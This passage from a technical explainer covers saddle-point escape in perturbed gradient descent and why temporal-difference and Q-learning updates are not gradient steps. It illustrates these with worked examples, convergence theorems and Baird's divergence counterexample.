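up to logarithmic factors, where F is the objective, F* its lowest value and μ₀ the initial distribution. If δ is proportional to √ε, both terms grow as 1/ε², which is the rate of perturbed gradient descent in finitely many dimensions. The price is that each perturbation needs second derivatives for every pair of particles, or a million pairs for a thousand particles. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest a cheaper estimate of the Hessian as future work.

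### Too little noise to leave a valley

Perturbed gradient descent closely resembles Langevin sampling, which adds much more noise and has a different purpose. Langevin sampling updates x to

x − η∇f(x) + √(2ητ)·w,

where w is a standard Gaussian vector and τ is the temperature. For small η, the run eventually visits each point x with a frequency proportional to e^(−f(x)/τ). At a high temperature it wanders widely, and at a low one it spends nearly all its time near the lowest points, though it may take extremely long to find them.

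The noise in Jin and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, with typical length r, corresponds to a temperature τ = ηr²/(2d), which falls as 1/d. On the two-minimum function with η = 0.5 and r = 0.01, τ is about 0.0000125. To cross from one minimum to the other, the run has to climb 0.25 to the saddle between them. The expected waiting time is roughly proportional to e^(0.25/τ), or e^20,000, a number with more than 8,000 digits. Leaving the saddle requires no climbing, so the same noise is enough to move the run off it within about a hundred steps.

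Stronger noise would carry the run over the barrier. With a step size of 0.1, Ge and colleagues' noise of length 1 corresponds to a temperature of 0.025 on this function, and the run would switch minima about once in a million steps. But noise that strong keeps the run from settling at the bottom of either valley. When the temperature is proportional to 1/d, the time to cross a barrier of fixed height grows exponentially with d. Jin and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Bovier and colleagues that reaching the full Langevin distribution can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with d.

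Perturbed gradient descent is a local search, so the quality of its result depends on the starting point unless every local minimum is global. If we add 0.1y to the two-minimum function, one minimum has a value of −0.35 and the other −0.15. A run that starts at y = 0.5 ends at the worse minimum, and the perturbations do not move it to the better one.

In 2017, Zhang, Liang and Charikar studied how long Langevin sampling takes only to reach a second-order stationary point. According to Jin and colleagues, this time is not exponential, but it still grows as a high power of d.

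### Kinks

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) and give the loss function kinks where the gradient jumps. A simple example is f(x) = |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A gradient step with step size 0.1 moves x from 0.01 to −0.09, which raises f from 0.01 to 0.09. However small the step size, f also rises from some starting points near the kink. The gradient of f has no finite Lipschitz constant ℓ, so the descent lemma fails, and so does the argument that a run which does not descend must stay near its start.

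The comparison of two runs also fails, because it requires the gradients of the two runs to be close when the runs are close. If a kink lies between the runs, their gradients differ by a fixed amount no matter how close the runs are. The error terms in the proof are then no longer small compared with the distance between them.

Escape can be easy even where the proof fails. The Hessian of |x| − |y| is zero wherever it exists, so a test for negative curvature detects nothing. Yet any push in the y direction from the kink at the origin leads downhill at a constant speed, which makes escape easier than at a smooth saddle.

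Flat regions are the more serious problem. Suppose a single ReLU unit with weight w should output 1 for input 1, so the loss is ½(max(w, 0) − 1)². The minimum is at w = 1, but for every negative w the loss is ½ and its first and second derivatives are zero. A starting point chosen uniformly between −1 and 1 has a one-half chance of being in this flat region. Every point there passes the second-order test, so the perturbed algorithm stops and returns it. If it kept adding noise of size 0.001, a run at w = −1 would need about a million perturbations to reach w = 0, where the flat region ends.

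For the special case of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points in the training of shallow ReLU* (2022) adapts the volume argument for random starts. It identifies which saddles the runs avoid in the limit but does not bound the time needed to escape them.

One can also round off the kinks, for instance by replacing max(z, 0) with log(1 + e^(kz))/k, which approaches the ReLU as k grows. The theorems then apply, but with worse constants. The second derivative of the rounded unit is as large as k/4, and its third derivative reaches about 0.096k². With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the third derivative alone gives a ρ of about 960. The tolerance √(ρε) for negative curvature is then about 3, so points where the loss curves downward quite sharply would count as approximate minima.

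## Why a Bellman update is not a gradient step

The escape theorems all concern updates that subtract the gradient of one fixed function, sometimes with noise added. A Bellman update leaves out part of the gradient, and what remains is usually not the gradient of any function, even though the code can differ from a regression routine by a single line. In this section, γ is again the discount factor and α is the step size.

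### The missing term

Suppose a learner represents values by a function V(s; θ), where θ is a list of parameters such as the weights of a neural network. In state s it receives a reward r and moves to state s′. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′; θ) − V(s; θ),

the gap between the bootstrapped target and the prediction. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning, TD(0), then makes the step

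θ ← θ + α δ ∇V(s; θ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Q-learning applies the same rule to Q(s, a; θ), with

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ),

where the maximum is over a′.

This looks like gradient descent on the squared error ½δ². But θ appears twice in δ, once in the prediction and once in the target, so a true gradient step on ½δ² would be

θ ← θ + α δ (∇V(s; θ) − γ∇V(s′; θ)).

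TD learning drops the term γ∇V(s′; θ). It moves the prediction towards the target without accounting for how the same change in θ moves the target, so its update is a semi-gradient step. When γ is zero, the target contains no estimate and the missing term vanishes. Karmakar (2020) points out in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* that linear TD(0) then becomes the least-mean-squares rule of ordinary regression.

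### Two samples of the next state

The missing term takes little computation, but including it gives the full gradient of ½δ², which is the wrong loss to minimize when the next state is random. The goal is for δ to average zero in each state, so the natural loss is the mean-squared Bellman error, which squares this average for each state and then averages over states. Its gradient in a state s is a product of two averages over the next state: the average of δ, and the average of γ∇V(s′; θ) − ∇V(s; θ). *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) explains that an unbiased estimate of this product needs two independent samples of the next state, one for each factor. A simulator that can return to s can supply them, but an agent acting in the world normally sees only one next state and cannot go back for another.

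Using the same next state in both factors minimises the average of δ² instead. This average exceeds the mean-squared Bellman error by the variance of the target, so minimising it also favours predictable targets. Suppose every episode starts in a state S, which leads to A or B with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from A or 0 from B. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.45 for S. A learner that has a separate parameter for each state and minimises the average of δ² estimates 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B. The estimate for A is wrong even though A always gives a reward of 1, because moving the values of A and B closer together reduces the errors at S. TD learning finds the correct values from the same data.

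If every state has only one possible next state, one sample is enough to estimate the full gradient without this bias. Full gradient descent can still be slow, as the cycle example below shows.

### The symmetry test

The easiest case to analyse is linear: V(s; θ) = φ(s)·θ, where φ(s) is a fixed list of features of the state. If the learner updates state s a fraction d(s) of the time, the average step is

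θ ← θ + α(b − Aθ), with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr.

The rows of Φ are the feature lists, D is the diagonal matrix of the fractions d(s), P holds the transition probabilities, and r is the list of expected rewards.

If b − Aθ were the gradient of some function g, its Jacobian, −A, would be the Hessian of g. A Hessian is symmetric because differentiating first by θ₁ and then by θ₂ gives the same result as the other order. So no such g exists unless A is symmetric, in which case the step is gradient descent on ½θᵀAθ − b·θ. Symmetry here means that a change in parameter j affects the update of parameter i exactly as the same change in parameter i affects the update of parameter j.

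ΦᵀDΦ is always symmetric, so only γΦᵀDPΦ can make A fail the symmetry test. It can do so because it pairs the features of the current state with those of the next. Similarly, for neural networks, the Jacobian of the average TD step at any θ consists of symmetric terms plus γ times the average of ∇V(s)∇V(s′)ᵀ. The semi-gradient step drops a term that would have added the transpose of this matrix and made the Jacobian symmetric.

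### A cycle of three states

Consider three states in a ring, where 1 always leads to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. Each state has its own parameter, so Φ is the identity matrix, and the learner visits each state a third of the time. With γ = 0.9, the rows of A are

(0.333, −0.3, 0), (0, 0.333, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0, 0.333).

The (1, 2) entry of A is −0.3 and the (2, 1) entry is 0, because raising the estimate for state 2 raises the target for state 1, but raising the estimate for state 1 has no effect on the update of state 2. So A is not symmetric, and no function has these updates as its gradient. A also has eigenvalues 1/30 (about 0.033) and 0.483 ± 0.260i, whereas a symmetric real matrix has only real eigenvalues.

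We can also see this by going around a circle of radius 1 centered on the fixed point, in the plane where the errors of the three states sum to zero. In one direction around the circle, the update field has a component of 0.26 along the path at every point. If the field were the negative gradient of some function, that function would fall by 0.26 · 2π, or about 1.63, over one lap. But the function must have the same value at the end of the lap as at the start, so no such function exists.

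The iteration converges all the same. The next table shows the errors, meaning the estimates minus the true values, for α = 1.

| Step | Error in state 1 | Error in state 2 | Error in state 3 | Length of the error vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.30 | −0.37 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.31 | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
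| 7 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Each step turns the error vector by about 27 degrees and shortens it by 42%, so the error spirals inward. After seven steps the vector points almost exactly the opposite way and is 46 times shorter. Gradient descent with a small step size cannot produce this spiral, because it shrinks the error along each Hessian eigenvector without changing its sign.

The rotation is easy to see with a step size of 3. The update then replaces each estimate with its whole target, so it is exactly the Bellman operator. An error of 1 in state 2 becomes an error of 0.9 in state 1, then 0.81 in state 3, and so on backwards around the ring. The errors shrink by the factor γ at each step because the operator is a contraction, so a lack of symmetry does not make the method unstable. With a small enough step size, the expected linear update converges as long as every eigenvalue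 of A has a positive real part.

The transitions here are deterministic, so the learner could use the full gradient of the squared error. That would be gradient descent on an actual function, but slower. If all three estimates are too high by the same amount, TD learning with α = 1 needs about 68 steps to reduce the error tenfold, and full-gradient descent needs about 690.

Passing the symmetry test does not guarantee convergence either. A learner with one parameter always passes, since a one-by-one matrix is symmetric, but TD learning with one parameter can still diverge if it updates states in the wrong proportions.

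### When linear TD converges

The cycle illustrates a general result. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning converges with probability one when it is on-policy, meaning that the learner updates states as it meets them while following the policy. In that case d(s) is the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends in s. The theorem requires features that are not redundant, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a chain that can get from every state to every other without a fixed period. The pure cycle has period three, so the theorem does not cover it. If each state repeats itself with a small probability, the theorem applies, and A is still not symmetric.

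The convergence proof for TD splits a full update into two operations, rather than showing that the update decreases some function. The Bellman operator shrinks the distance between any two lists of values to at most γ times its previous size, where the distance weights each state's squared difference by d(s). A projection then replaces the result with the nearest list that the features can represent, which never increases this distance. Together they form a contraction with a single fixed point θ*, and the average TD step always has a positive component towards θ*. If d(s) does not match the policy, the Bellman operator may no longer be a contraction in that distance, and the guarantee no longer holds.

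TD's limit is generally not the best approximation that the features allow. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, shows that the limit's distance from the true values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best approximation, or ten times when γ = 0.9. If the features can represent the true values exactly, TD finds them.

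### Chains that look the same backwards

Some chains do make TD learning a gradient method. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it goes from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that the average on-policy TD step on such a chain is exactly a gradient descent step on half of

γ‖V_θ − V‖²_Dir + (1 − γ)‖V_θ − V‖²_D,

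where V_θ is the list of estimates and V the list of true values. The second norm is the average squared error over states, weighted by d(s). The first, the Dirichlet norm, is half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next. It ignores a constant error that is the same everywhere.

The average TD step can fail the symmetry test for a gradient because it pairs the gradient at the current state with the value at the next state. The gradient of the error also pairs the gradient at the next state with the value at the current one. The two pairings have the same average when the chain is reversible, meaning that it makes every transition equally often in both directions. Otherwise, computing the missing pairing would require data on which states lead into a given state and the rewards for those transitions.

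Ollivier's theorem covers any smooth parameterisation, including neural networks. If V_θ is nonlinear in θ, the expression above can have strict saddle points. The theorems of Jin and colleagues then apply unchanged to the average TD step, as long as the function's gradient and Hessian are Lipschitz. The policy has to stay fixed, because changing it changes the function.

Few reinforcement-learning problems are reversible, however, because the agent must be able to undo every move. This rules out problems that involve burning fuel, capturing a chess piece or finishing an episode. The main exception is navigation, where the agent picks its next position directly and can always step back. Reversibility also depends on the environment, so an agent cannot check it from its policy alone. In the three-state ring, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability has a symmetric A with eigenvalues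 0.033, 0.483 and 0.483. These are the real parts of the eigenvalues in the one-way cycle, so making the walk reversible removes only the rotation.

*Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) shows that TD can converge even when the chain is only partly reversible. Its reversibility coefficient compares the symmetric part of D(I − γP) with the part that causes rotation. The coefficient is infinite for a reversible chain and about 7.9 for the one-way cycle. The condition number of ∇V∇Vᵀ is large when changes in θ can move the values much more easily in some directions than in others. If this number stays below the reversibility coefficient at every θ, the average TD update with infinitesimal steps converges to the true values from any start.

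This condition requires at least as many parameters as states, so it does not cover the large problems for which people use neural networks. It does explain how learning goes wrong, though. Rotation is harmless when the learner can follow it, but a nonlinear function that can represent only some lists of values may block the inward part of the motion and not the rest. Summing k rewards before bootstrapping weakens the requirement exponentially in k, partly because the discount on the bootstrapped value falls to γᵏ.

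### A splitting of the gradient

For linear features, something close to Ollivier's result holds without reversibility. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, consider the quadratic

f(θ) = (1 − γ)‖V_θ − V_θ*‖²_D + γ‖V_θ − V_θ*‖²_Dir,

which measures the distance to the fixed point of TD learning. It equals (θ − θ*)ᵀS(θ − θ*), where S = ½(A + Aᵀ) is the symmetric part of A. The average TD step moves along −A(θ − θ*), while half a gradient step on f moves along −S(θ − θ*). Liu and Olshevsky call a linear field B(θ − θ*) a splitting of the gradient of f when B + Bᵀ = 2S, as is the case for A. The two fields differ by an antisymmetric matrix, which accounts for the rotation.

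An antisymmetric matrix always moves a vector at right angles to itself. The TD direction b − Aθ therefore has exactly the same component towards θ* as half the negative gradient of f:

(θ* − θ)·(b − Aθ) = f(θ).

One step then changes the squared distance to θ* by −2αf(θ) + α²‖b − Aθ‖². In the first step of the table, f is 0.967 and ‖b − Aθ‖² is 0.602, so the squared distance falls from 2 to 0.67. For small enough α, the first term dominates. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent on convex functions use only the update's component towards the minimum, so they carry over to on-policy linear TD almost unchanged.

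A step against a splitting of f's gradient can raise f. For example, the field (x + 4y, 10y − 4x) is a splitting of the gradient of f(x, y) = x² + 10y². At the point (1, 0.18), a small step against this field moves the point closer to the minimum at the origin but raises f. The splitting argument also relies on f being a convex quadratic with one minimum, so it does not cover saddle points or neural networks.

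The identity also shows which errors TD learning corrects quickly. Earlier bounds on the error of TD learning contained a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which diverges as γ approaches 1. Liu and Olshevsky analysed a version that keeps the parameters in a bounded set and averages them over T steps of size 1/√T. They bounded the expected value of f for this average by a term of order 1/√T without that factor, apart from an allowance for how slowly the chain mixes. Since the Dirichlet part of f keeps its weight as γ approaches 1, TD learns the differences between states at a rate that does not deteriorate, and only the overall level is learned slowly. In the cycle with α = 1, errors that add up to zero shrink tenfold in about 4 steps, compared with 68 for an error common to all three states. With γ = 0.99, the common error would take about 690 steps and the others would take about as long as before.

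The overall level of the values doesn't affect which action looks best. A learner that needs the level can estimate it separately, because the average value over the states is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Liu and Olshevsky proved an error bound for TD with this correction in which powers of 1/(1 − γ) multiply only a term of order 1/T, which soon becomes negligible.

### A regression whose target moves

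The view that comes closest to optimisation gives the target its own copy of the parameters. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, define

H(θ, w) = ½ · the average over s of (E[r + γV(s′; θ)] − V(s; w))²,

where E averages over rewards and next states. The target parameters θ determine the bootstrapped target and the online parameters w determine the prediction. With θ fixed, H is an ordinary regression loss in w. Its gradient with respect to w, taken at w = θ, is exactly minus the average TD step. So TD takes one gradient step on H(θ, ·), copies the result into θ, and then faces a new regression problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had already remarked in 1997 that each step is steepest descent on an error function that changes from one step to the next.

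Suppose all three estimates in the cycle are too high by 1. The targets are then too high by 0.9, and H is 0.005. One step with α = 1 reduces the error in the estimates to 0.967 and H to 0.0022. Copying the new estimates into the target then lowers the targets too, and H rises to 0.0047. Most of the reduction in H on each regression problem disappears when the next one begins, although the estimates do improve.

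Deep Q-learning computes its targets from a separate network that it updates only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed for many gradient steps. Fitted value iteration instead solves each regression exactly before moving the target. In the cycle, taking K gradient steps between target updates multiplies an error common to all states by 0.9 + 0.1 · (2/3)ᴷ per target update. This factor is 0.967 for K = 1 and 0.913 for K = 5. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 68 gradient steps with K = 1 and about 127, spread over 25 target updates, with K = 5. Even solving every regression exactly shrinks the error only by the factor γ per update.

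Asadi and colleagues explain convergence by comparing two forces. The optimisation force measures how strongly the gradient of H with respect to w responds to w, and the target force measures how strongly it responds to θ. When every state in the cycle has the same error, the forces are 0.333 and 0.3, so the optimisation force is slightly larger. With linear features, the forces correspond to the two parts of A, the symmetric ΦᵀDΦ and the possibly asymmetric γΦᵀDPΦ. When the first dominates the second, the iteration converges even if the states do not come from the policy's long-run distribution. Asadi and colleagues prove this for any number of steps between target updates, and extend it to some losses and function approximators beyond the linear case.

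*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) gives a similar condition for very wide two-layer neural networks. For each frozen target, added noise and regularisation pull the distribution of weights towards a unique minimiser. If this pull is stronger than the sensitivity of the loss to the target, training converges exponentially fast to a single fixed point. Regularisation shifts that fixed point away from the true values by an amount that the paper bounds.

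In all these results, each target update gives a different function H(θ, ·). The escape proofs must add up decreases in a single function, and a decrease in one of these functions cannot be added to a decrease in the next.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning adds a further complication, since its target contains a maximum. Take one state with two actions that both lead back to it, and let q₁ and q₂ be the estimates of their values. If the learner tries each action half the time and γ = 0.9, the Jacobian of the average update has the rows

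(−0.05, 0) and (0.45, −0.5) when q₁ > q₂,

(−0.5, 0.45) and (0, −0.05) when q₂ > q₁.

Neither matrix is symmetric, so the update fails the test on both sides of q₁ = q₂. Both matrices have real eigenvalues, −0.05 and −0.5, so a field can fail the test without spiralling. The update is continuous at q₁ = q₂, but its Jacobian jumps there. The analogue of the smoothness constant ℓ is finite, but the analogue of the Hessian-Lipschitz constant ρ is infinite. The jump in the Jacobian is milder than the kink of a ReLU network, where the gradient itself can jump, but it still violates a condition of the escape theorems.

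If the two actions give the same reward, the fixed point lies exactly on the kink. With a reward of 1, it is q₁ = q₂ = 10. The Jacobian does not exist there, so we cannot use its eigenvalues to tell whether the fixed point is unstable. In this example we know it is stable because the values are stored in a full table, which makes the Bellman update a contraction. There may be no such argument for a neural network.

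Besides having kinks, the average update can jump when the learner gathers data by mostly taking the action that currently looks best. The fractions in D then change abruptly whenever a different action starts to look best.

Soft Q-learning, which Settai and colleagues also analyse, removes the kink by replacing the maximum with τ log(e^(q₁/τ) + e^(q₂/τ)). A smaller temperature τ gives a closer approximation, but the second derivative of this smoothed maximum can be as large as 1/(4τ), or 25 for τ = 0.01. In the example with two actions, the Jacobian is still asymmetric except where q₁ = q₂.

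## Which parts of the escape proof survive without a gradient

Suppose a learner replaces x by x + ηF(x), where F is any smooth field of update directions. Gradient descent uses F = −∇f, and the average TD step also has this form. The fixed points are the zeros of F, where the update's Jacobian is I + ηJ and J is the Jacobian of F. Small displacements from an unstable fixed point grow exponentially whether or not F is a gradient, so much of the local part of the escape proof still works. The argument that limits how often a run can get stuck no longer works, because it relies on a function that decreases along the run.

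### A run that escapes and never settles

Consider the field in the plane with components

dx/dt = x − y − x(x² + y²) and dy/dt = x + y − y(x² + y²).

The distance r from the origin changes at the rate r − r³, and the point turns around the origin at a constant one radian per unit of time, so the origin is the only fixed point. A run inside the circle of radius 1 spirals outwards, and a run outside it spirals inwards. The Jacobian at the origin has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). It is not symmetric, and its eigenvalues are 1 ± i, so the origin is unstable.

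A run that starts exactly at the origin stays there until noise moves it. The table shows a run that starts at (0.001, 0), with η = 0.1 and no further noise.

| Step | Distance from the origin | Length of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The escape looks just like an escape from a saddle, with a long plateau and then fast movement. But afterwards the run circles the origin forever, completing a lap about every 63 steps. Adding a random displacement of about 0.01 to each coordinate at every step makes the radius fluctuate by about 0.02 but does not stop the circling. The run cannot settle because the only fixed point is the one it has left.

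### The steps of the proof, one by one

The escape proof begins with the descent lemma, which limits the number of escapes because f can fall by only f(x₀) − f* in total. On the circle of radius 1, the planar field has length 1 and points along the circle, so, like the three-state cycle, it fails the one-lap test and is not the negative gradient of any f. Without such an f, nothing limits how often a run can return to the same place.

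A run can even return to the saddle it escaped, as it does in the field (y, x − x³). The Jacobian at the origin has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same as for gradient descent on −xy, so the first derivatives there cannot show that the field is not a gradient. With infinitesimal steps, y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/4 stays constant along a run, so a run from (0.01, 0) travels out to x = 1.41, turns back, reaches (0.01, 0) again after about 12.7 units of time, and then repeats this loop forever. An algorithm that perturbs x near every saddle would have no limit on the number of perturbations.

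The next step of the proof is "improve or localize", which shows that a gradient run must stay close to its start if it lowers f only a little. A general field has no f, and substitutes for it do not work in the same way. On the planar circle, for example, the length of F stays constant while the run moves up to 2 away from its start. The obvious substitute for Bellman updates is the mean-squared Bellman error, but TD steps do not follow its gradient.

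We can partly repair the proof by separating runs that leave a ball of radius S around the fixed point within T steps from those that stay inside. For runs that stay inside, the Jacobian is nearly constant, so we can still compare two nearby runs. For runs that leave, gradient descent guarantees a drop in f, but there is no such guarantee without a gradient.

With a symmetric Hessian, the gap between two runs keeps pointing along one eigenvector e₁. At the origin of the planar field, each step lengthens the gap by about 10% and turns it by about 5 degrees, so after about 17 steps it points at right angles to its original direction. This rotation is harmless here because the gap grows at the same rate in every direction.

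Eigenvectors that are nearly parallel cause more trouble. Suppose J has rows (1, 10) and (0, −1). With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by the matrix with rows (1.1, 1) and (0, 0.9). A gap along the first axis grows by 10% per step, as it would at an ordinary saddle. But an error of size 1 along the second axis becomes an error of about 5 · 1.1ᵗ along the first, compared with at most 1.1ᵗ for a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues. Jin and colleagues chose their constants to keep the total error below half of the main term, and an error five times larger could cancel that term.

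Making the ball about five times smaller would fix this example. But in general the amplification factor has no fixed limit and can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the waiting time may no longer depend only logarithmically on dimension. If the factor is moderate, the last step of the proof still works, because the stuck region is thin and a random perturbation probably misses it.

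The stopping test in the 2017 algorithm checks whether f has fallen far enough since the last perturbation, so it can't be applied to a general field, which need not be the gradient of any f. Testing whether the run has moved away from the saved point instead is unreliable. Suppose each step multiplies the displacement from a fixed point by the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). The fixed point is stable because both eigenvalues are 0.9, but a displacement along the second axis grows to 3.9 times its original length by about the tenth step and takes 35 steps to become shorter than it was at the start. A test after ten steps would wrongly report an escape. On the planar circle, the length of F never falls below 1, so an algorithm that perturbs or stops only where the update is small would keep running.

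### Almost every start avoids an unstable fixed point

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extended their volume argument from gradient descent to any continuously differentiable map whose Jacobian is invertible at every point, whether or not the map comes from an objective function. The set of starting points from which such a map converges to an unstable fixed point has zero volume. The average TD update with a smooth value function meets these conditions if the step size is small enough and the Jacobian of the update field is bounded. Q-learning does not, because the maximum in its target is not differentiable everywhere.

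Invertibility matters because a map that collapses a region to a point can send many starting points to an unstable fixed point. For example, a smooth map on the line can double x near zero but send every x between 2 and 3 to zero. Zero is unstable, yet a random start has a positive chance of ending there. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) weakened the condition, requiring the Jacobian to be invertible only at almost every point. The planar example needs this weaker condition because, with η = 0.1, the Jacobian of its update is singular on two circles, of radius about 1.93 and 3.31, which have zero area.

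Noise can take the place of a random start. Pemantle's 1990 theorem and Brandière and Duflo's version of it do not require the update to follow a gradient. *On strict convergence of stochastic gradients* (Benaim, 2018) states the latter for steps x + γₙ(F(x) + noise), where F is a general smooth field and the step sizes γₙ shrink but have an infinite sum. The noise must have mean zero and bounded variance, and must keep some component in the unstable directions, but not necessarily in the others. The run then has probability zero of converging to an unstable fixed point. *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes* (2023) corrects several theorems from Brandière and Duflo's work.

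Benaim points out that the proofs establish a property he calls repulsion, which is stronger than having probability zero of being the limit. A point is repulsive if it has a neighbourhood that the run always leaves again, however late it is found there. To show the difference, he uses an urn that starts with one black and one white ball. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of white balls converges to a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Any particular share, such as 0.5, therefore has probability zero of being the limit, although nothing pushes the process away from it.

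Two later results cover more realistic algorithms. *Stochastic optimization with momentum* (Barakat, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) proved avoidance for noisy methods whose rule changes over time, including momentum methods and a version of the optimiser Adam, if the noise acts in certain directions. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement on the direction of the noise. The proof fixes the sequence of random samples and shows that, for almost every sequence, the set of starting points that lead to an unstable fixed point has zero volume. The noise may therefore vanish at the fixed point or miss the unstable directions.

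Qiu and colleagues require each sampled update to be invertible, but they require smoothness only near the unstable fixed points. These conditions can hold for Q-learning with linear features if the learner draws its transitions independently from a fixed distribution, the step sizes shrink suitably, and no two actions tie for the maximum at the fixed point. Without such ties, the kinks in the update lie away from the fixed point and don't violate the smoothness condition.

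| Result | Update rule | What prevents convergence | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One smooth map, Jacobian invertible everywhere | Random start | Constant |
| Muşat and Boumal | One smooth map, Jacobian invertible almost everywhere | Random start | Constant |
| Benaim, after Brandière and Duflo | Smooth field plus noise | Noise in the unstable directions | Shrinking |
| Qiu and colleagues | Sampled maps, each invertible | Random start | Shrinking |

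In all four rows, the result is that the run, with probability one, does not converge to an unstable fixed point. None of these results limits how long the run may stay near the point before leaving. Even for gradient descent, a random start alone does not give a polynomial bound on escape time in general, as Du and colleagues showed by constructing a chain of saddles.

The theorems also don't establish where a run ends up. A run that avoids an unstable point may converge to a good or bad fixed point, cycle forever, or grow without bound.

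Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, studied this problem for games in which one player minimises a function and the other maximises it. The players' updates form a vector field that is generally not a gradient. For a broad family of noisy algorithms, the paper proves that runs avoid unstable sets with probability one, and that a run near an attractor stays near it with high probability. But the attractor may contain no stationary point. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, nearly every run leaves an unstable point but ends up in an attracting set near it, so the paper concludes that an algorithm can avoid an unstable point without escaping it.

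They also found that noise can do harm, because an unstable cycle may surround a good solution and repel noisy runs from it. *Escaping limit cycles* (2023) has a planar field with a similar layout. Its only stationary point is the origin, which is surrounded by a repelling cycle at radius 3/4 and an attracting one at radius 1. A run inside the inner cycle spirals towards the origin, but a push across that cycle sends the run to the outer one.

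### When the update rule changes over time

A reinforcement learner's update map changes whenever its policy, data or step size changes, and the iterates can then converge to an unstable fixed point from every starting point. For example, suppose one update doubles x and divides y by ten, and another divides x by ten and doubles y. Both are invertible and have an unstable fixed point at the origin. Alternating between them multiplies both coordinates by 0.2 every two steps, so every run converges to the origin.

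*A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) gives a more extreme example with two matrices. The first has rows (0, 0) and (−1/5, 2) and eigenvalues 0 and 2. The second has rows (198, 1/5) and (0, 2) and eigenvalues 198 and 2. Applying the second matrix twice and then the first, and then repeating these three steps, takes every starting point to exactly zero. Starting from (1, 1), the run reaches (39,244, 4) after two steps, (0, −7,840.8) after three and (0, 0) after six.

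In both examples, one map shrinks the directions in which the other grows. Muşat and Boumal prove that avoidance does hold if all the maps share one division of the space into directions that may grow and directions that do not, and if the growth does not fade too quickly. Gradient descent with step sizes proportional to 1/k meets both conditions. Its maps share a division because the Hessian's eigenvectors at a given saddle do not depend on the step size. A learner that switches policies has no such guarantee, since a new policy can change the Jacobian's eigenvectors as well as its eigenvalues.

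### When the correct answer is the unstable one

For a minimisation problem, avoiding unstable fixed points is good news, because strict saddles and maxima are never the answer. A Bellman update can make the correct value estimate unstable. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* contain a simple example. Two states have features 1 and 2, so with a single weight w their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second with no reward. Suppose that all rewards are zero, so that w = 0 is correct, and that the learner updates only the first state. The temporal-difference error is 2γw − w, and each step gives

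w ← w(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% per step. A learner that starts at w = 10 has an error of 8. Updating w to 10.8 increases the error to 8.64, because the target rises more than the estimate. If γ is above 0.5, w diverges for any positive step size and any start except zero. A learner that starts at zero, the correct answer, stays there until something perturbs it, and after a perturbation of 0.001, w passes 1 in 90 steps.

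Because this example has only one weight, its update is a gradient step on the function −0.4w². The correct answer, w = 0, is the maximum of this function, which decreases without bound on either side. Perturbed gradient descent would work as intended and leave the maximum quickly, but that would move the weight away from the correct answer, because the function does not measure the accuracy of the values.

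The example is off-policy, meaning the learner updates states in different proportions from those in which the policy visits them. Suppose the second state leads back to itself. Then an update there lowers w by 4%, so w still grows if the learner updates both states equally often, but shrinks if it updates the second at least twice as often as the first. Divergence of this kind needs off-policy updates, bootstrapped targets and function approximation together, a combination that Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the deadly triad.

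Baird's counterexample from 1995 has seven states and eight weights. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, every reward is zero, and γ = 0.99. The data come from another policy, which visits all seven states equally often. Setting all weights to zero gives the correct values, yet the weights diverge for any positive step size. They diverge even when the learner uses exact averages over next states instead of samples, so sampling noise is not the cause. With exact averages and step size α = 0.01, the fastest-growing combination of weights increases by about 0.24% per sweep through the states, or tenfold in about 960 sweeps. The learner would converge if it updated the states in the proportions in which the evaluated policy visits them.

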